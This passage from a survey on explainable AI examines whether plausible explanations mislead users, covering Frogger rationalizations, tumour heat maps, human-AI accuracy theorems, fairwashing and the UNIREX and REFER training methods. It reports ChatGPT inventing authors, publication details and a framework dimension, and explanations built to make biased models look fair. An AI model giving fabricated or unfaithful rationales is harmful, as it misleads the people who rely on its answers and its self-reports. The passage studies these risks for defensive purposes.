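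In the 2019 experiments, the researchers took moves from human players and fed them to the network, which supplied the reasons. The explanations therefore had no machine's reasoning to match. The setup was a sensible way to test how the sentences sound, but the results cannot show whether the method gives insight into an artificial agent.

The preference for complete-view explanations is also a problem when the agent itself sees only part of the screen. Ehsan and colleagues had found that an agent could learn to play well when it saw only a limited area around the frog, so they gave the focused-view network the same window. If the complete-view network generated explanations of such an agent's moves, they could mention a log that the agent had no information about. People would then prefer explanations that credit the agent with more knowledge and foresight than it has.

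This is more serious because of how participants hoped to use the explanations. One wanted the more detailed robot because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". But if a network generated the reasoning to sound human, correcting it may not fix the robot's behavior. Others wanted to hear about plans in advance so they could catch mistakes, which would work only if the robot were following the plan it stated.

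A person working beside a robot may not need to know how it computes its moves. If the robot says it is waiting for a gap in the traffic, and it reliably moves when there is one, the explanation is useful however the robot made the decision. This is probably the best defence of the approach, but it depends on the explanations predicting behaviour, which the experiments did not test. They did measure people's confidence, which a robot's maker would welcome even if the robot did not deserve it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn about this conflict of incentives. The 2017 paper suggested testing how inaccurate an explanation could be before people's confidence and rapport suffered. If people stayed confident despite very inaccurate explanations, that would be an argument against using confidence as the measure.

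### Misleading people without intending to

In *Explainability pitfalls*, two of the same researchers distinguish the harm that well-meant explanations can do from "dark patterns", which are designs that deliberately trick users (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024). Their main example is an experiment from their own line of research, again with an explaining robot, an announcing robot and a numerical one, and with participants with and without a background in AI. The numerical robot, included only for comparison, recited its Q-values without saying what they were.

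Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. Participants with a background in AI associated numbers with logical thinking. They voted the numerical robot the least understandable but considered it more intelligent. Many of them also thought they could use the numbers later, although Q-values show only which move an agent rates highest, not why. People without that background took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

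This result complicates both sides' arguments. The numbers were real readings from the agent, so they were faithful within their limits, but they still misled people. They also made the robot more persuasive, even though they were neither intelligible nor humanlike. Avoiding invented explanations therefore doesn't prevent misplaced trust. We also can't judge how much an explanation influences people by how satisfied they are with it, since people in the 2017 study had ranked a robot reciting numbers last. Ehsan and Riedl now recommend designing explanations that make users reflect instead of just accepting them, for example by showing how the robot's choice would change in a different situation.

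Ehsan and Riedl's position on language models has moved in the same direction. In *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), they describe asking ChatGPT to summarise a paper they had written. The summary named the wrong authors, gave false but believable publication details, and listed three dimensions for the paper's framework, "social, technical, and cultural", when it had only the first two. One of the paper's authors almost missed the extra dimension. They doubt that access to the model's weights would have helped. A school pupil who wants to use ChatGPT for homework gains nothing from learning what activates a particular neuron.

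They still defend explanations that do not look inside the model, but they now judge them by actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps its user make a better decision or take an effective step. With a language model, users most need to know whether they can rely on an answer. A system could break a question into smaller ones that are easier to check, which would make the model's errors easier to notice. This would give users a basis for doubting the answer, unlike a robot's humanlike story about its move. The fluent summary with the invented dimension fails the same test.

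Faithfulness may also not be enough to make an explanation actionable. Ehsan and Riedl imagine a salesman whose pricing software recommends a price and correctly lists the factors it used, including sales targets, costs and what other clients pay. He offers that price and the client walks out. It would have helped him more to know that most of his colleagues had rejected the software's recommendation, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of the pandemic. None of this was in the model, so even a completely faithful explanation would have left it out.

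### Understanding without literal truth

Philosophers of science support the communication argument in a different way. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the purpose of an explanation is to produce understanding, and that representations that are not literally true can help people understand. A subway map, for example, changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way. Páez thinks that a fully true explanation of an opaque neural network's decision is impossible, so he wants researchers to look for simpler models that people can grasp. How simple they should be depends on the user's knowledge and available time, factors he says researchers have neglected.

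This argument supports simplifying explanations, but people can easily stretch it to justify inventing them. The subway map must still show the right lines, stations and connections. Páez wants simplified models to be "as faithful to the original model as possible", with full disclosure of where they break down. He counts the Frogger group's rationalizations among the natural-language explanations that are not true in the required sense, "regardless of how plausible they appear". In his view, explanations that deal only with inputs and outputs give a limited kind of understanding, are more likely to be adapted to what users prefer and expect, and do not help to establish who is responsible when a decision does harm.

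Two of the cases he discusses help to separate acceptable falsehoods from unacceptable ones. In the first, from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a man believes that vandals burned down his house, but the cause was faulty wiring. The man does not understand why his house burned down. In the second, an engineer uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is false, but it would be strange to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse, because the theory is very nearly right about bridges. The man's belief about the fire is not close to the truth. A decision tree that imitates a neural network in most cases is like the engineer's theory, while a plausible reason that had no influence on the decision is like the man's belief about vandals.

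Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, draw on Páez to defend explanations that approximate a model from its record of inputs and outputs. Critics have called the understanding these explanations provide "ersatz", and object that any match with the model's real reasoning is due to chance. Hatherley and colleagues reply that medical experts' explanations often do not match the mental process behind their judgements either, but that others still rely on them. They cite an experiment in which approximate explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. A doctor who can do this knows something true about the system and can better decide how much weight to give it. They also cite a gain in accuracy among radiologists.

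The comparison with human experts has limits. Besides the outside evidence that Barez and colleagues mention, people know from experience roughly how human judgement goes wrong, and this knowledge may not apply to a machine. The experiment on prediction is better support, because it tests what people learned from the explanations rather than how much they liked them. But the explanations Hatherley and colleagues defend, such as maps of the image regions that influenced a diagnosis, are estimates of what affected the model's output. Evidence that rough estimates are useful does not extend to reasons a system generates because they sound right.

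### Giving reasons for an answer and saying how it arose

Part of the disagreement disappears if people say which question an explanation should answer. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a report on developing AI systems that do not make false statements, distinguishes two kinds of explanation a system can give for a statement. A "rationalising" explanation shows why the statement is rational to believe, using an argument, evidence or a proof. A "process" explanation describes how the system came to believe it, for instance by finding it on Wikipedia. Only the process explanation has to be faithful to what happened inside the system.

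A rationalising explanation, or justification, has to meet other standards. Its premises must be true and must support the conclusion. A reader can often check this without knowing anything about the model, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. This answers some of the objections to convincing explanations. Evans and colleagues also note that it is hard to give a true justification for a false statement, so requiring a system to justify what it says with true premises somewhat discourages falsehoods.

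The pressure is weaker if explanations only have to be true. A system could mention three true facts in favour of a diagnosis and leave out the blood test that counts against it. Evans and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a system could deceive people by sharing only some of the consequences of an action. They also warn against justifications that are plausible but rest on false premises. A good justification therefore has to be true and complete, and how convincing it seems is at most a rough sign of these qualities.

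Many of the Frogger explanations mix the two kinds. If a robot says that it moved forward because no truck was near, anyone can check the board for a truck, and an empty road is a good reason to move. But the robot is also claiming that it moved for that reason, which nobody can confirm by looking at the board. The designers could have avoided this second claim by having the system say only that moving forward was safe because no truck was near. Listeners might have found this a little less friendly, but they would have had the same reason to approve of the move.

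Jacovi and colleagues make the same distinction between why a behaviour occurred and why it is correct, and limit their account to the first question. Other writers combine the two. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that explainability seeks "causal explanations" for a model's outputs, and then that it gives users "comprehensible justification" for them. A sound medical argument could provide such a justification even if it had nothing to do with what caused the output. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) would not call a language model's account of its own output an explanation, because it does not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. He thinks it can still be valuable for promoting critical thinking.

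### Making an odd reason clear

People who want to know how a model reached its answer need to be able to follow the explanation, but they don't have to find the model's reasons convincing. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* illustrates the difference with an image classifier that tells bees from flies. The classifier labels a picture "bee", and a coloured overlay shows which region mattered most. If the overlay covers the bee, viewers can easily connect it with the answer. If it lies elsewhere, they must guess whether the classifier or the overlay is wrong, or whether that region contains a clue they missed.

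Now a caption says that the classifier relied on features of the flower. The flower is still a poor reason to classify the image as a bee, and the explanation still scores low when compared with what a person would have marked. But viewers now understand the explanation, and can conclude that the classifier may fail on a bee in flight or mistake a fly on a flower for a bee. Plausible features are therefore only one way to make an explanation understandable. The paper adds that researchers who select for plausibility may neglect the other ways, and may miss cases where a model has found a real pattern that people did not know about.

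The bee and flower example is a constructed case, not an experiment, and it assumes that the overlay is accurate. The paper says that the argument applies mainly to plausibility computed as overlap with human annotations. If people rated the explanation instead, the caption might well raise its score, because raters often reward clarity. So the example shows that an explanation can be intelligible without resembling a human's, but not that clarity and persuasiveness are independent in practice.

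Another objection is that people will dismiss a strange explanation even if they understand it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations that do not fit users' existing ideas can hinder the adoption of a system that would have helped them. However, it describes an incoherent explanation more exactly as one that conflicts with the user's ideas "without being clear why". This suggests explaining the conflict, as the caption does, rather than replacing the strange reason with a familiar one. Some users will still reject a good system because its reasons are odd, but they would be right to be suspicious of a classifier that recognises bees by the flower.

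Clear explanations can still draw on the way people naturally think about behaviour, without inventing anything to sound human. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. Dirt on its camera made it read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so it was going too fast when it met a bump that it could not have detected, and it left the road. People readily understand this account, which covers how the car represented the sign, what caused the error, and what contributed from outside. If they had heard only that the car was speeding, some might have concluded that its software disregards speed limits. Readers tend to fill gaps with assumptions about how a person would have behaved, so an omission can mislead them as much as a false statement.

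An explanation in humanlike language can mislead people even when its facts are right. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which both computer science students trained in AI and non-experts attributed human mental abilities to an AI system, and did so more strongly when it explained itself in everyday language. A sentence such as "I read the sign as 50" is easy to follow, but it may encourage people to expect the car to notice, as a driver would, that 50 is an unlikely limit for a narrow street.

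Language models have made it much easier to put explanations into words. SHAP is a widely used method that calculates how much each feature of an input, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, moved a prediction away from the average. The results are normally shown as a chart. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) describes a pilot study in which users preferred stories written by a language model to these charts on several measures. A story that only puts the chart into words can be as faithful as the chart. But the same paper reports that such stories now also add context and reasoning from the language model's general knowledge. Suppose the chart shows that age raised a patient's predicted risk, and the story adds that this is because arteries stiffen over time. The addition may be medically correct, but the SHAP calculation provides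 no evidence that the prediction had anything to do with arteries.

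## What plausible explanations do to trust and shared decisions

The people who watched the Frogger robots liked humanlike explanations and said the explanations gave them confidence. Confidence helps people only if they are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. A patient benefits from a diagnostic system when the doctor and the system together get more diagnoses right, but an explanation can make the doctor more confident without improving their joint accuracy.

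### Trust in one answer and trust in the system

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* distinguishes local trust, a user's trust in a single prediction such as a suggested diagnosis for one patient, from global trust, the user's trust in the system as a whole. The paper argues that plausible explanations raise local trust because people usually take a good argument as a sign that its conclusion is true. This habit works fairly well between people, who consider it dishonest to argue convincingly for something false. But the usual explanation methods don't tie an explanation's plausibility to whether the answer is right, so developers who tune a method for plausibility alone make the model's wrong answers more convincing along with its right ones.

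The paper calls a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction misleading, even if the explanation is faithful. Suppose a model grades a brain tumour by its bright rim, as a surgeon might, and gets the grade wrong. A faithful heat map, which colours the parts of the image that mattered most, will highlight the rim and give the surgeon another reason to accept the wrong grade. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns of the more familiar danger that plausible but unfaithful explanations will deceive users about the model. More faithful explanations would reduce that danger, but the surgeon could still accept the wrong grade.

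*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* predicts that misleading explanations will eventually reduce global trust too. The prediction comes from research on trust between people. Such trust grows as their behaviour becomes predictable, and a single serious violation can destroy it. A doctor who discovers that the system gave a persuasive explanation for a wrong diagnosis can no longer tell from its explanations when to rely on it.

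One objection is that many users will never notice the errors, so they will keep trusting the system and will benefit if it is more accurate than they are. In response, the paper argues that winning trust this way is unethical because it leaves users open to manipulation. It also proves that these users can at best match the accuracy the system has on its own.

### Accepting right and wrong advice equally often

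The theorem concerns complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI decide more accurately together than either does alone. In each case, the person either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and decides alone. Let A be the AI's accuracy, H the person's accuracy and q the share of answers that the person accepts. If the person is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, then the AI is right in a share A of the accepted cases. If the person is also as accurate as usual on the other cases, the accuracy of the pair is

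T = q × A + (1 − q) × H

This is a weighted average of A and H, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. Take an AI that is right in 85% of cases, a person who is right in 80%, and an acceptance rate of 90%:

T = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.845

The pair does better than the person but slightly worse than the AI. More plausible explanations might raise acceptance to 100% and accuracy to 0.85, but then the person would contribute nothing. If the person were more accurate than the AI, at 0.90, plausible explanations that raised acceptance from 50% to 90% would lower the pair's accuracy from 0.875 to 0.855.

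### Accepting right advice more often

The second theorem covers people who accept right and wrong answers at different rates. Let r be the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers. The pair is right if the person accepts a right answer, or rejects any answer and then decides correctly alone:

T = A × r + H × [A × (1 − r) + (1 − A) × (1 − w)]

Suppose the person accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. In 2,000 cases, the AI gives 1,700 right answers and 300 wrong ones. The person accepts 1,615 of the right answers, and rejects 85 right and 180 wrong ones. The person then decides those 265 cases alone and gets 80% of them, or 212, right. Together, the person and the AI get 1,827 cases right, an accuracy of 91.35%. The AI alone would have got 1,700 right, and the person alone 1,600.

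To beat the AI, the pair must gain more from correcting its wrong answers than it loses when the person rejects a right answer and then makes a mistake:

H × (1 − A) × (1 − w) > (1 − H) × A × (1 − r)

In the example, the gain is 144 cases and the loss is 17. To beat the person, the pair must gain more from right answers that save the person from a mistake than it loses from wrong answers that replace a correct judgement:

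(1 − H) × A × r > H × (1 − A) × w

Here the gain is 323 cases and the loss is 96. Both conditions can hold only if r is greater than w, so the person has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. The next table, which keeps the AI's accuracy at 0.85 and the person's at 0.80, shows that this is not always enough.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of the pair |
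|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.850 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.845 |
| 95% | 40% | 0.914 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.869 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.847 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.822 |

A person who accepts 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones can partly tell them apart, but rejects so many right answers that the pair does worse than the AI alone. The least reliable marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example failed for the same reason. In the bottom row, wrong answers come with more convincing explanations than right ones, and the pair does even worse.

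The more accurate the AI is relative to the person, the better the person must be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. With the accuracies in the table, a person who accepts 90% of right answers can accept up to about 86% of wrong ones before the pair becomes less accurate than the AI alone. If the AI's accuracy were 0.95 and the person's 0.70, the limit would be about 19%. Simulations in the paper show the same pattern. Explanations, however good, can therefore do little to improve on the answers of an AI that is much more accurate than its user.

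### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume that people are as accurate on the cases where they reject the AI's answer as they are on average. People who know their own strengths can be more accurate on those cases. Suppose that the person in the first example rejects the AI's answer in only the easiest 10% of cases and gets all of them right. The pair's accuracy is then 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.865, which is better than either alone, although acceptance is still unrelated to the AI's errors. When plausibility is uninformative, the first theorem therefore rules out complementary performance only if the person has no other good basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject.

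People can also do worse if the AI fails on cases they find hard too. Suppose the person's overall accuracy is still 0.80, but only 0.50 on the cases the AI gets wrong. If the person accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the pair's accuracy falls from 0.9135 to about 0.889.

The paper acknowledges as a limitation that people do not always accept or reject an answer outright. A doctor may add the AI's suggestion to a list of possible diagnoses and weigh it against the others. The formulas also count all errors equally, although missing an aggressive tumour may be much worse than a false alarm.

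### How neurosurgeons used an AI's answers and heat maps

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, studied such decisions with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training. Each received 25 brain scans and had to say whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower grade. Twenty-nine finished the survey. For each scan, they gave their own judgement and could revise it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing a heat map. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans. The researchers had compared 16 heat-map methods and chosen the one that scored as most faithful to the model.

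The neurosurgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw the heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and neither form of help made them significantly more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 88.0%.

| | Right without AI | Right with the AI's answer | Right with the answer and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
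| AI right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

After seeing the AI's answers, the neurosurgeons corrected 36 mistakes and made eight new ones. Seeing the heat maps next led them to change only 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. The heat maps barely helped them catch the AI's errors, and on the scans the AI got wrong, they still did worse than they had without the AI. They had also found these scans harder from the start, so the theorems' assumption about accuracy does not hold here.

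The order of the steps may have hidden some of the heat maps' effect, because participants had already committed to an answer twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. Showing the explanation before the answer might give a different result. But Jin and colleagues cite earlier experiments on eye disease, guessing people's ages and criminal justice that had similar results. In those experiments, the AI's answer made people more accurate, but explaining which features mattered did not improve their accuracy further.

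### Whether plausibility made the neurosurgeons accept the answers

The neurosurgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely each heat map matched their clinical judgement. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* uses a later analysis of these ratings as its main evidence that plausible explanations increase local trust. The mean rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions in which the neurosurgeon's final answer agreed with the AI's, and 3.82 for the 95 in which it did not. The difference was statistically significant, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was.

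Agreement is only a proxy for acceptance, because the study did not record whether participants accepted the AI's answer. With two possible grades, a neurosurgeon who ignored the AI would still often agree with it, and 615 of the 759 answers matched the AI's before participants saw the AI's answer. The paper argues that such cases blur the comparison, so the true effect of plausibility is probably larger.

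People could also find an explanation plausible because they already agree with the AI's answer. A neurosurgeon who has diagnosed a glioblastoma from a particular region of a scan will probably say that a heat map highlighting that region matches their judgement, and will also tend to agree with an AI that diagnoses a glioblastoma. Adjusting for the difficulty of the scan does not remove this problem. A direct test would show people the same answer with a more or less plausible explanation, chosen at random, and record how often they accept the answer.

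The study provides less support for the prediction about global trust. Participants rated their trust in the AI at 5.31 out of 10 before they knew anything about it, 6.72 after they saw how accurate it was, and 6.62 after using it with its explanations. The explanations barely changed the trust that the accuracy figures had produced. However, the published procedure does not mention telling participants the correct grades. If they didn't learn which answers were wrong, they had little opportunity to feel deceived.

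Interviews suggest one reason the heat maps had so little effect. *Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025) quotes a neurosurgeon who said that "the color maps were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything". The same neurosurgeon compared them to answering the question of what makes a car move with a picture of the dashboard that has red on the accelerator and various buttons. Another could see where the map was directing attention, but not why those spots mattered. A doctor cannot use an explanation to catch an error without understanding what it implies about the answer. These doctors wanted text and context, which have more to do with making an explanation understandable than with making it resemble their own reasoning.

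### Choosing the most plausible explanation method

Choosing an explanation method for its plausibility without changing the model leaves the model's mistakes in place and may make the explanations of those mistakes more convincing. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* tested this on 16 heat-map methods. The researchers trained five networks, identical except for their random starting weights, to grade brain tumours, and applied each method to 74 scans per network. They measured plausibility as the share of the highlighted area that fell inside human-drawn outlines of the lesion. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility was high but the network gave the correct grade a low probability.

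Methods with higher average plausibility also produced a higher percentage of misleading explanations, and the rank correlation was high. This follows partly from the definitions, because a method that highlights the tumour more often will also do so for more of the wrong predictions, unless it can distinguish them from the right ones. The analysis therefore mainly shows that the more plausible methods were not generally more plausible only when the prediction was right.

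The methods also differed in how faithful they were, so unfaithful methods might have caused the pattern. Five of the more faithful ones showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a reliable test.

A method's plausibility may vary from task to task. When the researchers compared 12 of the methods on brain tumours and on knee injuries, the average scores for the two tasks were only moderately correlated. A developer who chose the most plausible method for one task could find that it ranks lower on another. All the methods together also scored significantly lower on knee injuries, where the networks were right in about 70% of cases, compared with 89% for brain tumours.

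### Explanations that hide a biased model

Someone with an interest in the outcome could choose explanations for their effect on trust, though nobody in these medical studies was trying to mislead the doctors. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this possibility with 47 law students and a biased model that predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The researchers showed the students various explanations of the model and asked whether they would trust it.

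The "black box" in this experiment was a model that people can read, so the researchers could show the actual model to people with legal knowledge and establish that they would not trust it. An explanation counted as misleading if it made people trust a model they would reject if they could see how it worked, and the experiment showed that such explanations could manipulate the students' trust. The experiment is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge, but the participants were students, and it measured their trust in the model rather than actual bail decisions.

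An explanation can closely match what a model does and still mislead. Imagine a bank that receives 500 loan applications from each of two groups, and a model that approves 300 from the first group and 250 from the second. The bank explains the model with a short list of rules that approves the same 550 people and 50 more from the second group. The rules match the model's decisions on 950 of the 1,000 applications, so they score 95% on a standard test of how well they imitate it. But they approve 300 people from each group, which hides the gap in approvals, and the only cases they get wrong are the 50 people who were denied loans because of the model's bias.

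In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) used experiments on real datasets to show that a company could produce explanations of this kind automatically. Fairwashing means using an explanation to present an unfair model as fair. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for lists of simple rules that closely imitate the model and also satisfy a measure of fairness. The company can use such a list to explain the whole model or to justify a single decision.

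Later work made the problem look harder to solve. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that an explanation built to justify decisions about one group of people could also justify later unfair decisions about others, and could sometimes be transferred to a different model. An auditor who tests the explanation on new cases may therefore find nothing wrong. The paper suggests calculating how fair and how unfair an explanation can look while still imitating the model closely. If the range is wide, the company has plenty of choice in how fair its explanation looks, so a fair-looking one is weak evidence that the model is fair.

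A company may be able to mislead people without saying anything false. In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), a bank favours one demographic group without a good reason. It could tell a rejected applicant that belonging to a different group would have changed the decision. Instead it says that the applicant would have received the loan with twice the income. Both statements may be true, but an applicant who hears only about income does not learn that they have grounds to contest the decision. Checking the accuracy of the statement about income would not reveal the omission. Someone would need to test whether changing only the applicant's group changes the decision.

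### Plausibility as a warning of error

The second theorem also supports a limited case for plausibility. If explanations look convincing when the model is right and strange when it is wrong, people can use them to decide when to accept its answers. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* accepts this, though it rejects plausibility as a criterion. It recommends treating plausibility as a means to other goals, such as catching errors. Researchers would then judge an explanation method by how strongly the plausibility of its explanations correlates with the quality of the model's decisions, not by how plausible the explanations are on average.

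A faithful explanation sometimes gives this warning by itself, as the highlighted snow does in the husky and wolf example. But a network can also use the right part of the input and still give the wrong answer, or use an unfamiliar clue that happens to be reliable.

Four scans from the neurosurgeon study illustrate both problems. The heat maps for two correct answers received mean ratings of 7.27 and 3.13, and the heat maps for two wrong answers received 4.13 and 6.65. Anyone who trusted the two answers with the highest ratings would have accepted one right answer and one wrong one. The researchers picked these scans as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often ratings mislead. The researchers also noted a possible problem with the recorded grade of the scan whose heat map was rated 6.65.

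Larger comparisons suggest that current heat maps give at best a weak warning of wrong predictions. An earlier study by the same team, cited in the paper, found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between explanations for right and wrong predictions on two medical tasks. Another of the team's studies, which tested 16 methods on brain tumours, found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions. The results differ partly because the studies used different measures, but neither suggests that a doctor could safely rely on plausibility alone. Heat maps also don't reliably reveal when a model depends on an irrelevant clue. In a chest X-ray study cited in the paper, only two of six methods were good at this.

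More plausible explanations do not necessarily help with text either. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) compared a conventional explanation of a simple classifier with one that presents the patterns found in a text as arguments for and against each answer. People found the arguments much more plausible, but the arguments did not stand out when people had to learn from the explanations or use them to help with live decisions. The paper suggests that plausibility may not have been necessary for those tasks. According to the paper, plausibility will probably still help in decision support, where users want reasons that fit their own thinking. However, convincing explanations of wrong answers are also most dangerous there.

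People could also test a convincing explanation better if the system gave them something to compare it with. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* suggests showing the second most likely answer with its own explanation. If the explanation for a low-grade tumour looks as good as the one for a glioblastoma, a surgeon learns that the explanations cannot determine which diagnosis is right. It also suggests telling users how often a system's explanations are misleading, much as a drug's label lists side effects.

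Developers who want implausible explanations to warn users of wrong answers should measure how often people accept right answers and wrong answers separately, because an overall acceptance rate combines the two. They should also compare explanations with an estimate of how likely the model is to be right. The estimate could give the same warning with less reading, and users do not have to know enough about tumours to recognise a strange explanation in order to use it.

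## Training models for faithfulness and plausibility together

The heat-map comparisons varied only the explanation method, not the networks. Developers can also train a model together with its explanations, aiming to make the explanations both faithful and plausible. Chan and colleagues proposed a method called UNIREX for doing this with highlights. They objected to both of the usual ways to produce highlights. Formulas that estimate each word's importance from the model's calculations have no trainable parts, so they can't be trained to pick the words a person would pick. Systems with a selector and a predictor are trainable, but they tend to make more mistakes because the predictor receives only part of the text.

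### How UNIREX works

UNIREX has a task model, which reads the whole text and gives the answer, and a highlighter, which scores every word and marks, for example, the top 10%. Training adjusts both parts to reduce one number, the loss:

loss = task loss + a × comprehensiveness loss + b × sufficiency loss + c × plausibility loss

The weights a, b and c set how much each goal counts. The task loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The comprehensiveness loss is high when the model stays confident without the highlighted words, and the sufficiency loss is high when it loses confidence when given only those words. The plausibility loss is high when the highlighter's scores differ from a human rationale.

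In the version with two separate networks, the task loss and both faithfulness losses change only the task model, while the plausibility loss changes only the highlighter. The faithfulness losses don't change the highlighter because training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change to it would affect the loss, and a tiny change to a word's score usually leaves the same words in the top 10%. The highlighter therefore learns to mark the words that people mark, and the task model learns to depend on those words. In another version, the two parts share the layers that process the text, so all the losses affect those layers.

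In the invented film review from earlier, deleting the five words that the annotator marked lowered the model's confidence only from 0.90 to 0.80. UNIREX would not look for words that matter more to the model. It would change the model until these words mattered. If p is the probability of the correct answer, the comprehensiveness loss is

max(−m, ln p(without the highlight) − ln p(full input)) + m

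The margin m stops the loss from falling without limit. With m = 1, the loss starts at 0.88. If training lowers the model's confidence to 0.30 when the five words are removed, the loss reaches zero. The highlight stays the same, but its comprehensiveness rises from 0.10 to 0.60 because training has changed the model to fit it.

### Results on five datasets

Chan and colleagues tested UNIREX on small text classifiers of the kind common in 2022. They measured faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy, rescaled each measure so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1, and averaged the three criteria into one score. Across five datasets, the best jointly trained version scored 32.9% higher than the strongest earlier method that also used human rationales.

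The separate measures are more informative. The table covers three of the datasets: SST (single sentences from film reviews), Movies (whole reviews) and MultiRC (questions about passages). The match with human rationales is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column shows accuracy for SST and an F1 score for the others.

| Dataset | Trained for | Comprehensiveness (higher = more faithful) | Sufficiency (lower = more faithful) | Match with human rationales | Task performance |
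|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Faithfulness only | 0.292 | 0.171 | 48.1 | 93.0 |
| SST | Plausibility only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 84.4 | 94.9 |
| SST | Both | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Movies | Faithfulness only | 0.505 | 0.122 | 9.1 | 93.3 |
| Movies | Plausibility only | 0.024 | 0.238 | 94.3 | 95.8 |
| Movies | Both | 0.283 | 0.216 | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| MultiRC | Faithfulness only | 0.505 | −0.071 | 18.8 | 66.2 |
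| MultiRC | Plausibility only | 0.127 | 0.322 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| MultiRC | Both | 0.135 | 0.165 | 71.9 | 67.5 |

On SST, joint training made the highlights far more humanlike than training for faithfulness alone did, with similar comprehensiveness and accuracy. Results were similar on the two sentence-length datasets not in the table. On the longer texts, joint training made the highlights much less faithful. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness was barely higher than with no faithfulness training.

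The comparison does not isolate the effect of the plausibility loss, because the faithfulness-only version took its highlights from a formula instead of a trained highlighter. When Chan and colleagues kept the formula and added the plausibility loss, comprehensiveness on MultiRC was 0.545, but the match with human rationales was only 19.1. No version did well on both measures on MultiRC. The results also varied between training runs, especially for joint training on Movies.

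The combined score hides these differences. The plausibility-only version was the least faithful of all the methods trained on human rationales, but it had a higher combined score than every earlier method because it did well on the other two criteria. Somebody who needs to know why a model gave an answer should not accept lower faithfulness in exchange for better results on those criteria.

### Letting the faithfulness losses train the highlighter

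*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) uses the faithfulness losses to train the highlighter as well as the task model, so the highlighter can learn to highlight words the task model relies on. The method shifts the word scores in a direction that should reduce the loss, checks which words enter or leave the highlight, and uses that difference to estimate how the highlighter should change. The combined score was 11% higher than the previous best on e-SNLI and 3% higher on CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions.

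Adding the extra losses raised token F1 on e-SNLI from 0.25 to 0.79 and comprehensiveness from 0.24 to 0.33, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. But on CoS-E, the researchers tried different weights for the losses and found a slight trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. Beyond a certain level, they could not improve both.

REFER's highlights also stayed fairly humanlike when the model was wrong, with a token F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.80 when it was right. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini conclude that the model does not rely strongly on the highlighted words when it makes a mistake. Sufficiency worsened from 0.05 to 0.16, which supports this conclusion, but comprehensiveness fell only from 0.33 to 0.31. Whether or not the model relies on the highlighted words, they give the user little warning of a mistake, because they support the right answer even though the model gave a wrong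 one.

A user study by Chan and colleagues shows how plausible highlights can confuse people. Five people looked at highlights on 50 SST sentences and guessed whether the model had classified each sentence as positive or negative. For one earlier system, a selector and predictor trained on human rationales, they guessed correctly only 41% of the time, worse than chance. Its highlights matched human rationales almost as well as UNIREX's, but it often misclassified sentences, such as labeling "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" as positive. Participants were nevertheless more confident in their guesses about this system than about any other in the study.

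Participants who saw UNIREX's highlights guessed the model's answer correctly 84% of the time. They rated how well the highlights fitted its answers at 3.96 out of 5, against 4.00 for highlights made by people. Without any highlights, participants guessed the correct label 92% of the time. The two tasks differ slightly, since a model's answer is not always the correct label, but the study provides no evidence that the highlights helped people predict the model's answer.

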